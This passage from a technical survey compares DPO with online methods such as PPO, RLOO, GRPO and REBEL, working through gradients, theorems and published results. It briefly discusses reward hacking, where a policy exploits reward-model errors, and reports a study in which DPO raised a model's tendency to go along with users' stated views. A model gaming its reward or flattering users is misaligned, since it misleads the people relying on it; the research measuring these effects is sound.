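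Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Including the answer's own reward in the mean only multiplies the leave-one-out advantage by $(k-1)/k$, so answer C gets −0.5 instead of −0.67 before the division.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.32, so C's advantage becomes −1.54. GRPO's advantages would be the same if the gaps between the rewards were ten times smaller. They depend on each answer's rank and the relative spacing of the rewards within the group, not on the absolute size of the gaps.

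Wang and colleagues point to two further differences between GRPO and PPO. First, PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before it computes advantages, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. Second, GRPO in its original form makes one update per batch, so the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this simplification in its analysis.

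Implementations also differ in how they average over tokens. The original objective divides each answer's total by its length, so at equal advantage a token in a 400-token answer gets a quarter the weight of one in a 100-token answer. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, commonly used libraries now average over all the tokens in the group, which removes this difference and makes training more stable.

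### Two answers, two coefficients

RLOO with two samples can be set directly beside DPO. With $k = 2$, each answer's baseline is the reward of the other, and the estimate becomes

$$\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)\nabla\log\pi(y_1) + \tfrac12(R_2-R_1)\nabla\log\pi(y_2) = \tfrac12(R_1-R_2)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big]$$

The bracket is the same difference of score vectors as in the DPO gradient. The coefficient contains the KL penalty as well as the rewards. Write Δ for the reward gap $r_1 - r_2$. The penalties on the two answers differ by β times the difference of their log-ratios, which is the implicit margin $m$ of answer 1 over answer 2. So $R_1 - R_2 = \Delta - m$, and the policy gradient has the coefficient

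$$\tfrac12(\Delta - m)$$

DPO has no Δ in its formula, only a label. The earlier average over 100 labelers, 73 of whom chose A, carries over to any gap. If labelers pick answer 1 with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, DPO's average coefficient is

$$\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(m)$$

The table gives values calculated from both formulas for a reward gap of 1, not experimental measurements. The values omit common factors such as the learning rate and the β in front of DPO's gradient. A positive value means the update widens the margin of answer 1 over answer 2, and a negative value means the update narrows it.

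| Implicit margin $m$ | Policy gradient, $\tfrac12(\Delta-m)$ | DPO averaged over labels, $\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 0.612 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.222 |

Both coefficients change sign where the implicit margin equals the reward gap, because the optimal policy of the shared objective has implicit rewards that match the true rewards up to a constant for each prompt. Near that point, the two methods differ only in step size. When both Δ and $m$ are small, $\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(m)$ is roughly a quarter of $\Delta - m$, so the DPO gradient on the policy's own samples, with fresh Bradley-Terry labels, is approximately the policy gradient multiplied by β/2.

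Far from that point, the policy gradient's coefficient grows in proportion to the mismatch, while DPO's always stays between −1 and 1. At a margin of zero, a reward gap of 5 gives 2.5 under the policy gradient and 0.493 under DPO, and a gap of 10 gives 5 and 0.500. DPO's coefficient is nearly the same for both gaps because labelers would be almost unanimous in either case. This bound also limits how much an error in the rewards can affect DPO. Under the policy gradient, a faulty reward model that overrates one answer by 50 points adds 25 to the size of that pair's coefficient, unless the developer normalises or caps the rewards first.

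The two gradients also differ in noise. At the optimum, $R$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the two-sample policy gradient is zero for every pair, whereas DPO's coefficient is zero only on average. With a gap and margin of 1, each vote for the better answer gives a coefficient of 0.269 and each vote for the worse one gives −0.731. Datasets usually have one vote per pair, so in DPO the policy has to average out disagreements between votes over many similar pairs. In RLHF the reward model does that averaging, as far as it can, before policy training begins.

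### Published versions of the link

Flet-Berliac and colleagues derive the two-answer gradient and prove that its average over the policy's own samples is twice the policy gradient, which explains the factor of ½. They also connect it to IPO. If every preferred answer gets a reward of ¼ and every rejected one −¼, the gap is always ½ and the coefficient $\Delta - m$ becomes $\tfrac12 - m$, which gives the IPO gradient with a target margin of ½. IPO can therefore be seen as a policy gradient on fixed pairs that assumes the same quality gap in every pair.

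Ordinary policy gradients require samples from the current policy, or a correction by probability ratios that can become extremely large. Flet-Berliac and colleagues' more surprising result is that the paired form requires neither in principle. They prove that if the data and the reference policy cover the same answers, maximising their paired objective leads to the optimal policy, whatever the proportions of answers in the data. This is probably because the coefficient is zero for every pair at the optimum, as the table shows, so it doesn't matter how often each pair appears.

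They illustrate this with three possible answers, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1, and a dataset dominated by the worst of them. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The paired gradient reached this policy. A policy gradient without a baseline, applied to the same fixed data, made the policy steadily worse. Using the policy's expected reward as a baseline helped but still led to the wrong policy, because the average score vector is no longer zero on off-policy data, so the choice of baseline changes the mean update. IPO also settled on a biased policy. The example is much simpler than real text generation, where a dataset never covers everything that a policy might write.

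Gao and colleagues' method, REBEL, arrives at the same coefficient by regression. It samples two answers and fits the change in their log-ratio to the gap in their rewards, using a squared loss. The gradient of that loss is proportional to $\Delta - m$ times the difference of score vectors, but here $m$ measures movement since the previous round of sampling, not since the frozen reference. They show that a linearised solution of the regression gives the leave-one-out pair update multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly each change of the parameters alters the policy's probabilities, so multiplying by its inverse shortens the step in directions that alter them strongly relative to directions that alter them weakly. In practice they skip the matrix and use an ordinary optimiser.

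Experiments with REBEL also provide a rare test of the coefficient itself. As one baseline, Gao and colleagues kept the online procedure but replaced the squared loss with the DPO loss, labelling the higher-scoring answer in each fresh pair as chosen. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. At 1.4 billion parameters, the DPO version won 47.2 per cent of comparisons and REBEL won 55.1 per cent. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 63.1 and 70.2 per cent. The differences are several times the spread between training runs, though REBEL had moved somewhat further from the starting model at both sizes.

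A further experiment also held the data fixed, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods on the same pairs, the best and worst of five sampled answers. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 48.3 per cent against 44.9 for DPO, but the two were nearly level on several other tests, including AlpacaEval's plain win rate. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage to the finer information in the reward gap. That is plausible, but switching from DPO to REBEL also changes the shape of the loss. Moreover, the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred, so DPO had no finite margin at which to stop. If Gao and colleagues had drawn the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, DPO's average coefficient would have been the one in the table.

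GRPO's link to DPO runs through groups of right and wrong answers. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and a fraction $p$ of the group is correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A few lines of algebra turn GRPO's update, without clipping or a KL term, into

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big[\text{average score vector of the correct answers} - \text{average score vector of the incorrect ones}\Big]$$

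GRPO in effect compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, because the difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs. With two correct answers out of eight, there are twelve pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this pairwise form for the clipped objective. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, for binary rewards and unclipped whole-answer updates, GRPO and DPO differ only by a positive weight on each pair.

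That theorem is true but weak, because it holds for every loss that raises the probability of a better answer and lowers that of a worse one, including the unlikelihood baseline that produced strings of "when". The methods differ in how they weight these changes. GRPO's weight depends on how many answers in the group were correct, while DPO's depends on how wrongly the policy ranks the pair. *ConSPO* (2026) treats GRPO's weighting as a defect because the credit an answer receives does not depend on the policy's current score gap between good and bad answers.

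When a GRPO group has only two answers and their rewards differ, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so the update is half the difference of the score vectors, regardless of the reward gap or the margin. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *It Takes Two*. Researchers had thought it unworkable because two samples give such a poor estimate of a mean. They report that groups of two performed on a par with groups of 16, with an eighth of the sampled answers and more than 70 per cent less training time. A constant coefficient can therefore work very well on fresh samples, although something very similar ruined a policy on a fixed dataset.

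### Differences outside the coefficient

The source of the answers probably explains much of that contrast. An online policy that solves a problem half the time produces one right and one wrong answer in 50 per cent of its two-sample groups. Once it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, only 9.5 per cent of groups are mixed, and the rest contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient shrinks because the policy makes the mistake less often. A fixed dataset repeats the same rejected answer at every pass, however unlikely the policy has made it, so the loss itself has to shrink the gradient, as DPO's does through its error weight.

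New samples can also be better than anything in the dataset. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as giving up exploration for simplicity and stability, and credits exploration for the effectiveness of GRPO and related methods on tasks with checkable answers. The coefficients in the table apply to a given pair and don't show which pairs training will encounter.

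The comparison also leaves out how credit is assigned within an answer. Two-sample RLOO and DPO have such similar gradients because both apply a single coefficient to all the tokens of an answer. PPO with a good critic does not fit this pattern, since it can reward the four ideas in answer C and penalise the repetition in the same update.

The comparison also assumes that Δ is known. Online training estimates it with a reward model, and if the estimate for a pair is off by half a point, the policy gradient drives the margin to a value that is also off by half a point. This error is systematic, so sampling more from the policy does not average it out. DPO learns directly from the labels, but it still has to generalise beyond the labelled pairs, and its mistakes are part of the policy itself, so no one can inspect them as scores.

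Finally, the shared stopping point requires a policy that can match every gap at once. Kang (2026) states in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that DPO is a rewriting of RLHF and produces the same policies, whether offline or round by round online, if training finds the true optimum and the available policies are exactly those that the available reward functions induce. In practice, training finds only an approximate optimum, and a reward network and a language model may not be able to represent the same preferences.

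Human choices can also rule out a perfect fit. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, but divide evenly between A and C. The first two results require margins of 1, which would put A ahead of C by 2, while the third requires a margin of 0. DPO converges to the point where its errors cancel over the dataset. With equal numbers of each comparison, A's margin over B is about 0.32. It falls to about 0.04 if there are ten times as many comparisons of A and C as of each other pair, and rises to 1 if A and C are never compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for any table of preferences and any sampling distribution that includes every answer, but generally no closed formula for it.

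RLHF requires the same compromise when fitting the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The policy stage can require a second compromise if the policy cannot match all of those scores. That stage balances the errors over the answers the policy currently generates, in proportions that change as the policy learns, whereas DPO balances its errors over the pairs its developers collected.

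## The case for offline training

If DPO and online reinforcement learning aim at the same optimal policy, a developer needs a good reason to choose online training, which takes more compute. Supporters of offline training doubt that there is one. They argue that sampling, the reward model and the value network are avoidable and that each adds a problem. Sampling slows every update, the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the value network can mispredict. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable, and presented DPO as a way to reach the same goal with a simple loss and almost no tuning. Their paper contains experiments, a theorem about which rewards DPO can represent, and an argument about noise in policy gradients.

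### The generality theorem

The theorem states that DPO's form of reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, excludes no preferences that a free-standing reward model could learn. To prove it, Rafailov and colleagues take any reward $r$ and subtract the partition-function term:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so $r'$ is equivalent to $r$. By the formula for the optimal policy, $r'$ also equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the form of DPO's implicit reward. Every class of equivalent rewards therefore contains one that DPO can represent.

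Among rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, exactly one can be DPO's implicit reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by $f(x)$. Then $\pi' = \pi\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every answer. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. In a toy case with β = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, rewards of 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.380 and −0.620, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. Training a reward model could produce either pair of rewards, so developers often normalise its scores. DPO's implicit reward doesn't need this step because it has no arbitrary offset.

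The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, which a language model's output layer does automatically. It does not cover training. Three further assumptions are needed to conclude that DPO will reach the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective.

One condition is a rich policy class. Without it, the two methods may not share an optimum. The derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of each answer independently, but a neural network has a limited number of parameters, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others. A network may also be able to recognise a valid proof but not write one.

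The case for offline training also depends on having enough data. Suppose three answers A, B and C are equally likely under the reference, β is 1, and the dataset compares only A and B, with a true reward gap of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 has the right margin between A and B. So does one with 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 (before rounding), although it nearly always answers C. The DPO loss is identical for both. RLHF also has to estimate the reward of C without comparisons that include it, but as C becomes more common, the policy stage of RLHF samples C, scores it and applies the KL penalty.

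The last point is exact optimisation. With one label per pair, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so a developer must decide when to stop training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, that stopping early matters for good results, and they tuned the size of the preference dataset along with the learning rate.

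PPO doesn't optimise exactly either, and its reward model learns from the same limited comparisons. The theorem shows that a method without a separate reward model need not be less expressive, but it doesn't show which method gets closer to the optimum in practice.

### The baseline argument

Rafailov and colleagues also use their framework to explain why PPO can be unstable. Moving the policy towards $\pi^*$ by minimising the KL divergence between them is the same as maximising

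$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The middle term acts as a baseline, but online methods cannot compute $Z(x)$ and need a substitute, such as a value network, which can be hard to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample. DPO needs no estimate because the term cancels in its loss.

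The algebra is right, but a policy gradient does not need this baseline. At the optimum, $\beta\log Z$ removes all the noise, but it can be a poor baseline earlier in training. In the toy case with β = 0.1, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.93, while the baseline that removes all the noise at the first update is the average reward, 0.5. RLOO and GRPO estimate such an average without a value network, so the argument is weaker against them than against PPO as used in 2023.

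The cancellation also happens in two-sample RLOO and REBEL, which compare fresh answers, so it doesn't depend on a fixed dataset. The baseline argument is a good reason to compare answers in pairs, but not a reason to prefer stored pairs over fresh ones.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In the film-review task, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. GPT-2-large continued openings of two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could plot true reward against KL divergence. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked all six pairs in each set. The researchers made 22 training runs across all the methods, varying how conservative each method was, and evaluated each run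 every 100 steps.

DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, so reward-model error cannot explain that gap. Since both methods optimize the same objective, these PPO runs must have fallen short of their optimum. This could be because reinforcement learning is hard to get right, or because the runs were poorly tuned. The task also suited DPO because the texts were short, the labels had no noise, and the pairs came from the same model that DPO then trained.

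For summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), all methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO about 57 per cent. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

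In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. This figure comes from 272 judgments by about two dozen volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly from computer science. Sampling error alone gives the figure a range of roughly 52 to 64 per cent. Two people judging the same pair of summaries agreed 65 per cent of the time.

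GPT-4's verdict on the same match-up depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO 47 per cent of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54 per cent when the prompt also asked for concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it came closer to human judgment. That choice was sensible, but a four-point lead is thin when rewording the question can move the result by seven. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes. Comparing two replies to "what is 7 plus 2", it preferred the dataset's answer, 11, to a rambling DPO answer that included the correct sum.

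The DPO and PPO summarisation policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 at temperature 0 and 0.31 at temperature 0.25, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for PPO. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have helped it generalise. The comparison covers only one change of domain, and the task was still summarisation.

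The dialogue experiment had no usable PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tested a published PPO-trained model from another group, with about 6 billion parameters, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion. This probably reflects a fault in that model more than the limits of PPO. They instead used a rough proxy for PPO, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this proxy with far less computation.

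For the film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and a modified one with normalised rewards and further tuning. Supporters of online training have argued that PPO would have done better still with better tuning. The paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. It also left open whether a slight fall in DPO's dialogue win rate late in training was a sign of over-optimisation.

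### OffSeeker: research agents without online training

A more recent case for offline training comes from research agents, models that answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. Online reinforcement learning is especially expensive for these agents because every sampled answer involves live searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline, starting from Qwen3-8B.

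Zhou and colleagues first generated 66,000 questions that require several linked searches. Stronger models attempted these with tools for searching, reading pages and running code, and filtering left 33,000 good trajectories (full records of the reasoning, tool calls and results) for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then produced several trajectories per question, and another language model scored them. The researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, and kept only pairs in which the first scored higher than the second. This left about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

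The table compares OffSeeker with three agents whose developers used online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker-8B, fine-tuned only | OffSeeker-8B after DPO | WebExplorer-8B | WebSailor-32B | WebSailor-v2-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 74.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 25.5 | 44.1 |
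| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 35.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 | – | 30.6 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | – |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 | – | – |

DPO improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points. OffSeeker beat the online-trained agent of its own size on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. It scored close to WebSailor-32B, which has four times as many parameters, but far behind the newer WebSailor-v2.

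Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong research agents do not require online reinforcement learning. Their results support this for agents at OffSeeker's level. In the same table, however, WebSailor-v2 gained between 6.7 and 15.8 points when its developers added reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, several times what DPO added to OffSeeker. Another agent, DeepDive-9B, gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning on two benchmarks and 3 points on a third. These agents differ in base model and data, so none of the gains isolates the effect of the training method. A direct test would train OffSeeker's fine-tuned checkpoint to completion with each method. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, but for only 50 steps, to measure the cost.

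Those 50 steps used about $350 of search queries, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. Bursts of queries also risked hitting the search provider's rate limits. Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that figure covers only the training runs, and collecting the trajectories also required live searches. Their generated questions took 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 trajectories would involve about 370,000 calls. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, that would cost about $370 if every call were a search, not counting discarded attempts or the trajectories behind the preference pairs. Offline training saves money through reuse, because anyone can train on the collected data again without paying for more searches.

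It is unclear from the paper how many times the DPO run used each preference pair. One pass over 21,000 pairs in batches of 512 takes about 41 updates, but the final model comes from step 200. Either the run made several passes or each step used fewer than 512 pairs.

### Offline stages in published recipes

Developers' own reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several recipes that use offline preference training, usually followed by some form of online training. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to maths or coding problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same order for Tülu 3, an earlier recipe for open models.

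*Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, one for general preferences and one for research agents. The developers chose DPO as a cheaper way to prepare the policy after they found that simple supervised fine-tuning could quickly damage the model's general abilities.

Other teams use the DPO loss online. *Ministral 3* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with online DPO, using a reward model to rank the answers. It reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and was particularly useful against faults such as answers that never end. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) starts with reinforcement learning. Its 8-billion-parameter model then receives only online DPO, while its 70-billion-parameter model receives offline DPO and then online DPO. The larger model keeps the offline stage because that stage improved performance across the board.

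| Model | Order of training | Offline preference stage | Online training after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Think and Instruct) | Supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, RLVR | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, RLVR | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Thomson | Continued pretraining, offline DPO in two stages, reinforcement learning | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
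| Apertus 1.5 70B | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO | Yes | Online DPO |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Reinforcement learning, online DPO | No | – |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, online DPO | No | – |
| OffSeeker | Supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO | Yes | None |

A handful of recipes cannot show how common the practice is, and Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent efforts to build reasoning models skipped preference training. Still, of the five recipes here with an offline preference stage, only OffSeeker's ends with it. Most of these developers consider offline training useful but not a replacement for online training.

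However, the order of the training stages alone does not show that offline DPO is bad at learning from preference pairs. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the later reinforcement learning mostly uses a different kind of feedback, such as whether an answer is correct, so DPO remains the stage that trains on preference pairs. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also includes chat prompts that a language model grades. *Ministral 3* is more relevant to the dispute because it compares offline and online versions of the same loss.

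Olmo 3 also provides a good argument for the offline stage. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, it got worse. But it improved when they used DPO on pairs that contrasted Qwen3 32B's answers with those of a much weaker model. The model apparently had little left to learn from imitating the better answers, but could still learn from the contrast. They report that the DPO stage also prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

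DPO also took little compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so each job used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. To produce Olmo 3.1 Think, the team then continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

An early offline stage can also have lasting side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often versions of Olmo-3-7B went along with a user's stated view. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. DPO on GPT-judged pairs produced less of this behaviour than DPO on the pairs of answers from strong and weak models, so the choice of data was at least partly responsible.

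## The case for online reinforcement learning

Supporters of online training reply that a fixed set of preference pairs contains no information about answers outside it. The DPO loss compares two stored texts, so it does not change if the policy also begins to favour a third text outside the dataset. Online reinforcement learning samples such texts, scores them and applies the KL penalty to them, so if one update makes a strange answer more common, a later update can make it less common.

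*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued for online reinforcement learning with a theorem, a counterexample and a set of experiments. It asked why the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO when PPO had produced ChatGPT and Claude. It concluded that DPO has a basic limitation and that PPO does much better once a few details of its set-up are right.

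### The subset theorem

For a given preference dataset, the PPO set contains every policy that comes from fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then maximising the KL-penalised reward. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The theorem states that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be PPO solutions.

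The inclusion follows from the algebra behind DPO. A policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest reward-model loss. If a reward model reaches this lowest loss, the implicit reward of its optimal policy differs from the model's score by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels in every comparison, so the policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss.

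DPO is therefore still vulnerable to reward hacking, even though it skips the reward model. If a reward model overrates some bad answer and PPO trains a policy to produce it, that policy also minimises the DPO loss.

Xu and colleagues use an example to show that the DPO set is larger. It has three possible answers and a dataset with one comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
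|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so $a = 0.1$ minimizes the loss as well as $a = 1$ does, and the remaining 0.9 can go to $y_3$. PPO cannot reach this solution because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so $y_3$, which has zero probability under the reference, stays at zero whatever its reward.

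"Solution" here means an exact optimum. The theorem compares sets of optima but does not determine which optimum in the DPO set a training run will find. A larger set would do no harm if training reliably found a good optimum in it.

### When every answer has some probability

A real language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the counterexample, which assumes a probability of zero, cannot occur in practice. Its relevance depends on how much of the result still holds when that probability is small but not zero.

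The DPO loss does not directly depend on the probability of an answer that was not compared. In the previous section's example, the loss was the same whether the policy gave the uncompared answer C a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

PPO's immunity depends on how the reward model scores $y_3$. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores $y_1$ one point above $y_2$. If the reward model gives $y_3$ the same score as $y_1$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If it scores $y_3$ one point above $y_1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and $y_3$ ends up with 98 per cent. A gap of only 0.62 makes $y_1$ and $y_3$ equally likely. The KL penalty therefore protects PPO only against reward errors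 that are small relative to β.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) raises another objection to Xu and colleagues' counterexample. It proves that if an answer outside the data has zero reference probability, DPO training leaves it at zero. The bad policy in the counterexample does minimise the loss, but training that starts from the reference never reaches it. The paper suggests that PPO's advantage on unseen answers comes from its regularisation towards the reference, and that the DPO loss itself may not be at fault.

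This is easy to check for a policy that stores a separate logit (a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability) for each answer. The margin depends only on the difference between the logits of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so DPO raises one, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the logit of $y_3$ unchanged.

The probability of $y_3$ can still grow, though. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer 1 per cent, the rejected answer 90 per cent and $y_3$ 9 per cent. When the log-ratio difference reaches 4.5 nats, the chosen and rejected answers have 34 per cent each and $y_3$ has 32 per cent, because the probability lost by the rejected answer must go to the other two. If training continues to 10 nats, $y_3$ falls back below 6 per cent.

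A neural network computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update on one pair also changes the logits of texts outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO training and found that it gradually fell, so the total probability of other answers must have risen. The paper attributes this to both the form of the loss and the fixed data.

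Those other answers need not be bad. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe a case where DPO makes both stored answers less likely and the best answer, which is not in the dataset, more likely. In their example, the policy scores answers by shared features, and one answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two. If the middle answer is preferred to the answer at one end, the update also makes the answer at the other end more likely. This helps if that answer is the best of the three, but the update would be the same if it were the worst.

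### Coverage and bounded rewards

Song and colleagues accept that DPO has this weakness but find the original counterexample too easy. It assumes that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, which implies an infinite reward gap under Bradley-Terry, and it sets no limit on the errors in DPO's implicit reward. In their counterexample, the implicit reward is nearly right on every answer the reference produces. If it is 0.01 too low on both $y_1$ and $y_2$, with β = 0.1, their probabilities add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the other 9.5 per cent goes to $y_3$. The reference never produces $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite.

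This version also requires the reference to give some answer zero probability, as does a later three-answer example in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). For references without zeros, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to its typical reward error times a coverage constant, the largest ratio between any policy's probability for an answer and the reference's. In the career-advice example, the reference gave answer A a log-probability of −125, so a policy that always writes A has a ratio of $e^{125}$, or more than $10^{54}$. The constant is at least that large, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful in practice.

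The guarantee for RLHF has the same form but a smaller constant, because the constant depends only on policies near the reference. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal RLHF policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues concede that without the limit on scores their counterexample would apply to RLHF too, since a reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score. They consider the assumption fair because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

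That point is fair, but the resulting limit on divergence from the reference policy can be very loose. Xu and colleagues clipped reward scores at 20 and set β to 0.1, which allows a divergence of 400 nats. A policy could stay within that limit while writing only answers that the reference would produce once in $10^{173}$ attempts.

Song and colleagues also tested the KL penalty directly. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and applies a KL penalty to fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy, so it needs no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over three runs, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did and won more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

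| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Applying the penalty to the policy's own answers therefore helps. But Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rates were still lower than those Gao and colleagues reported for PPO in a similar set-up, so online training probably contributes more than the penalty alone.

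### Experiments on safety and dialogue

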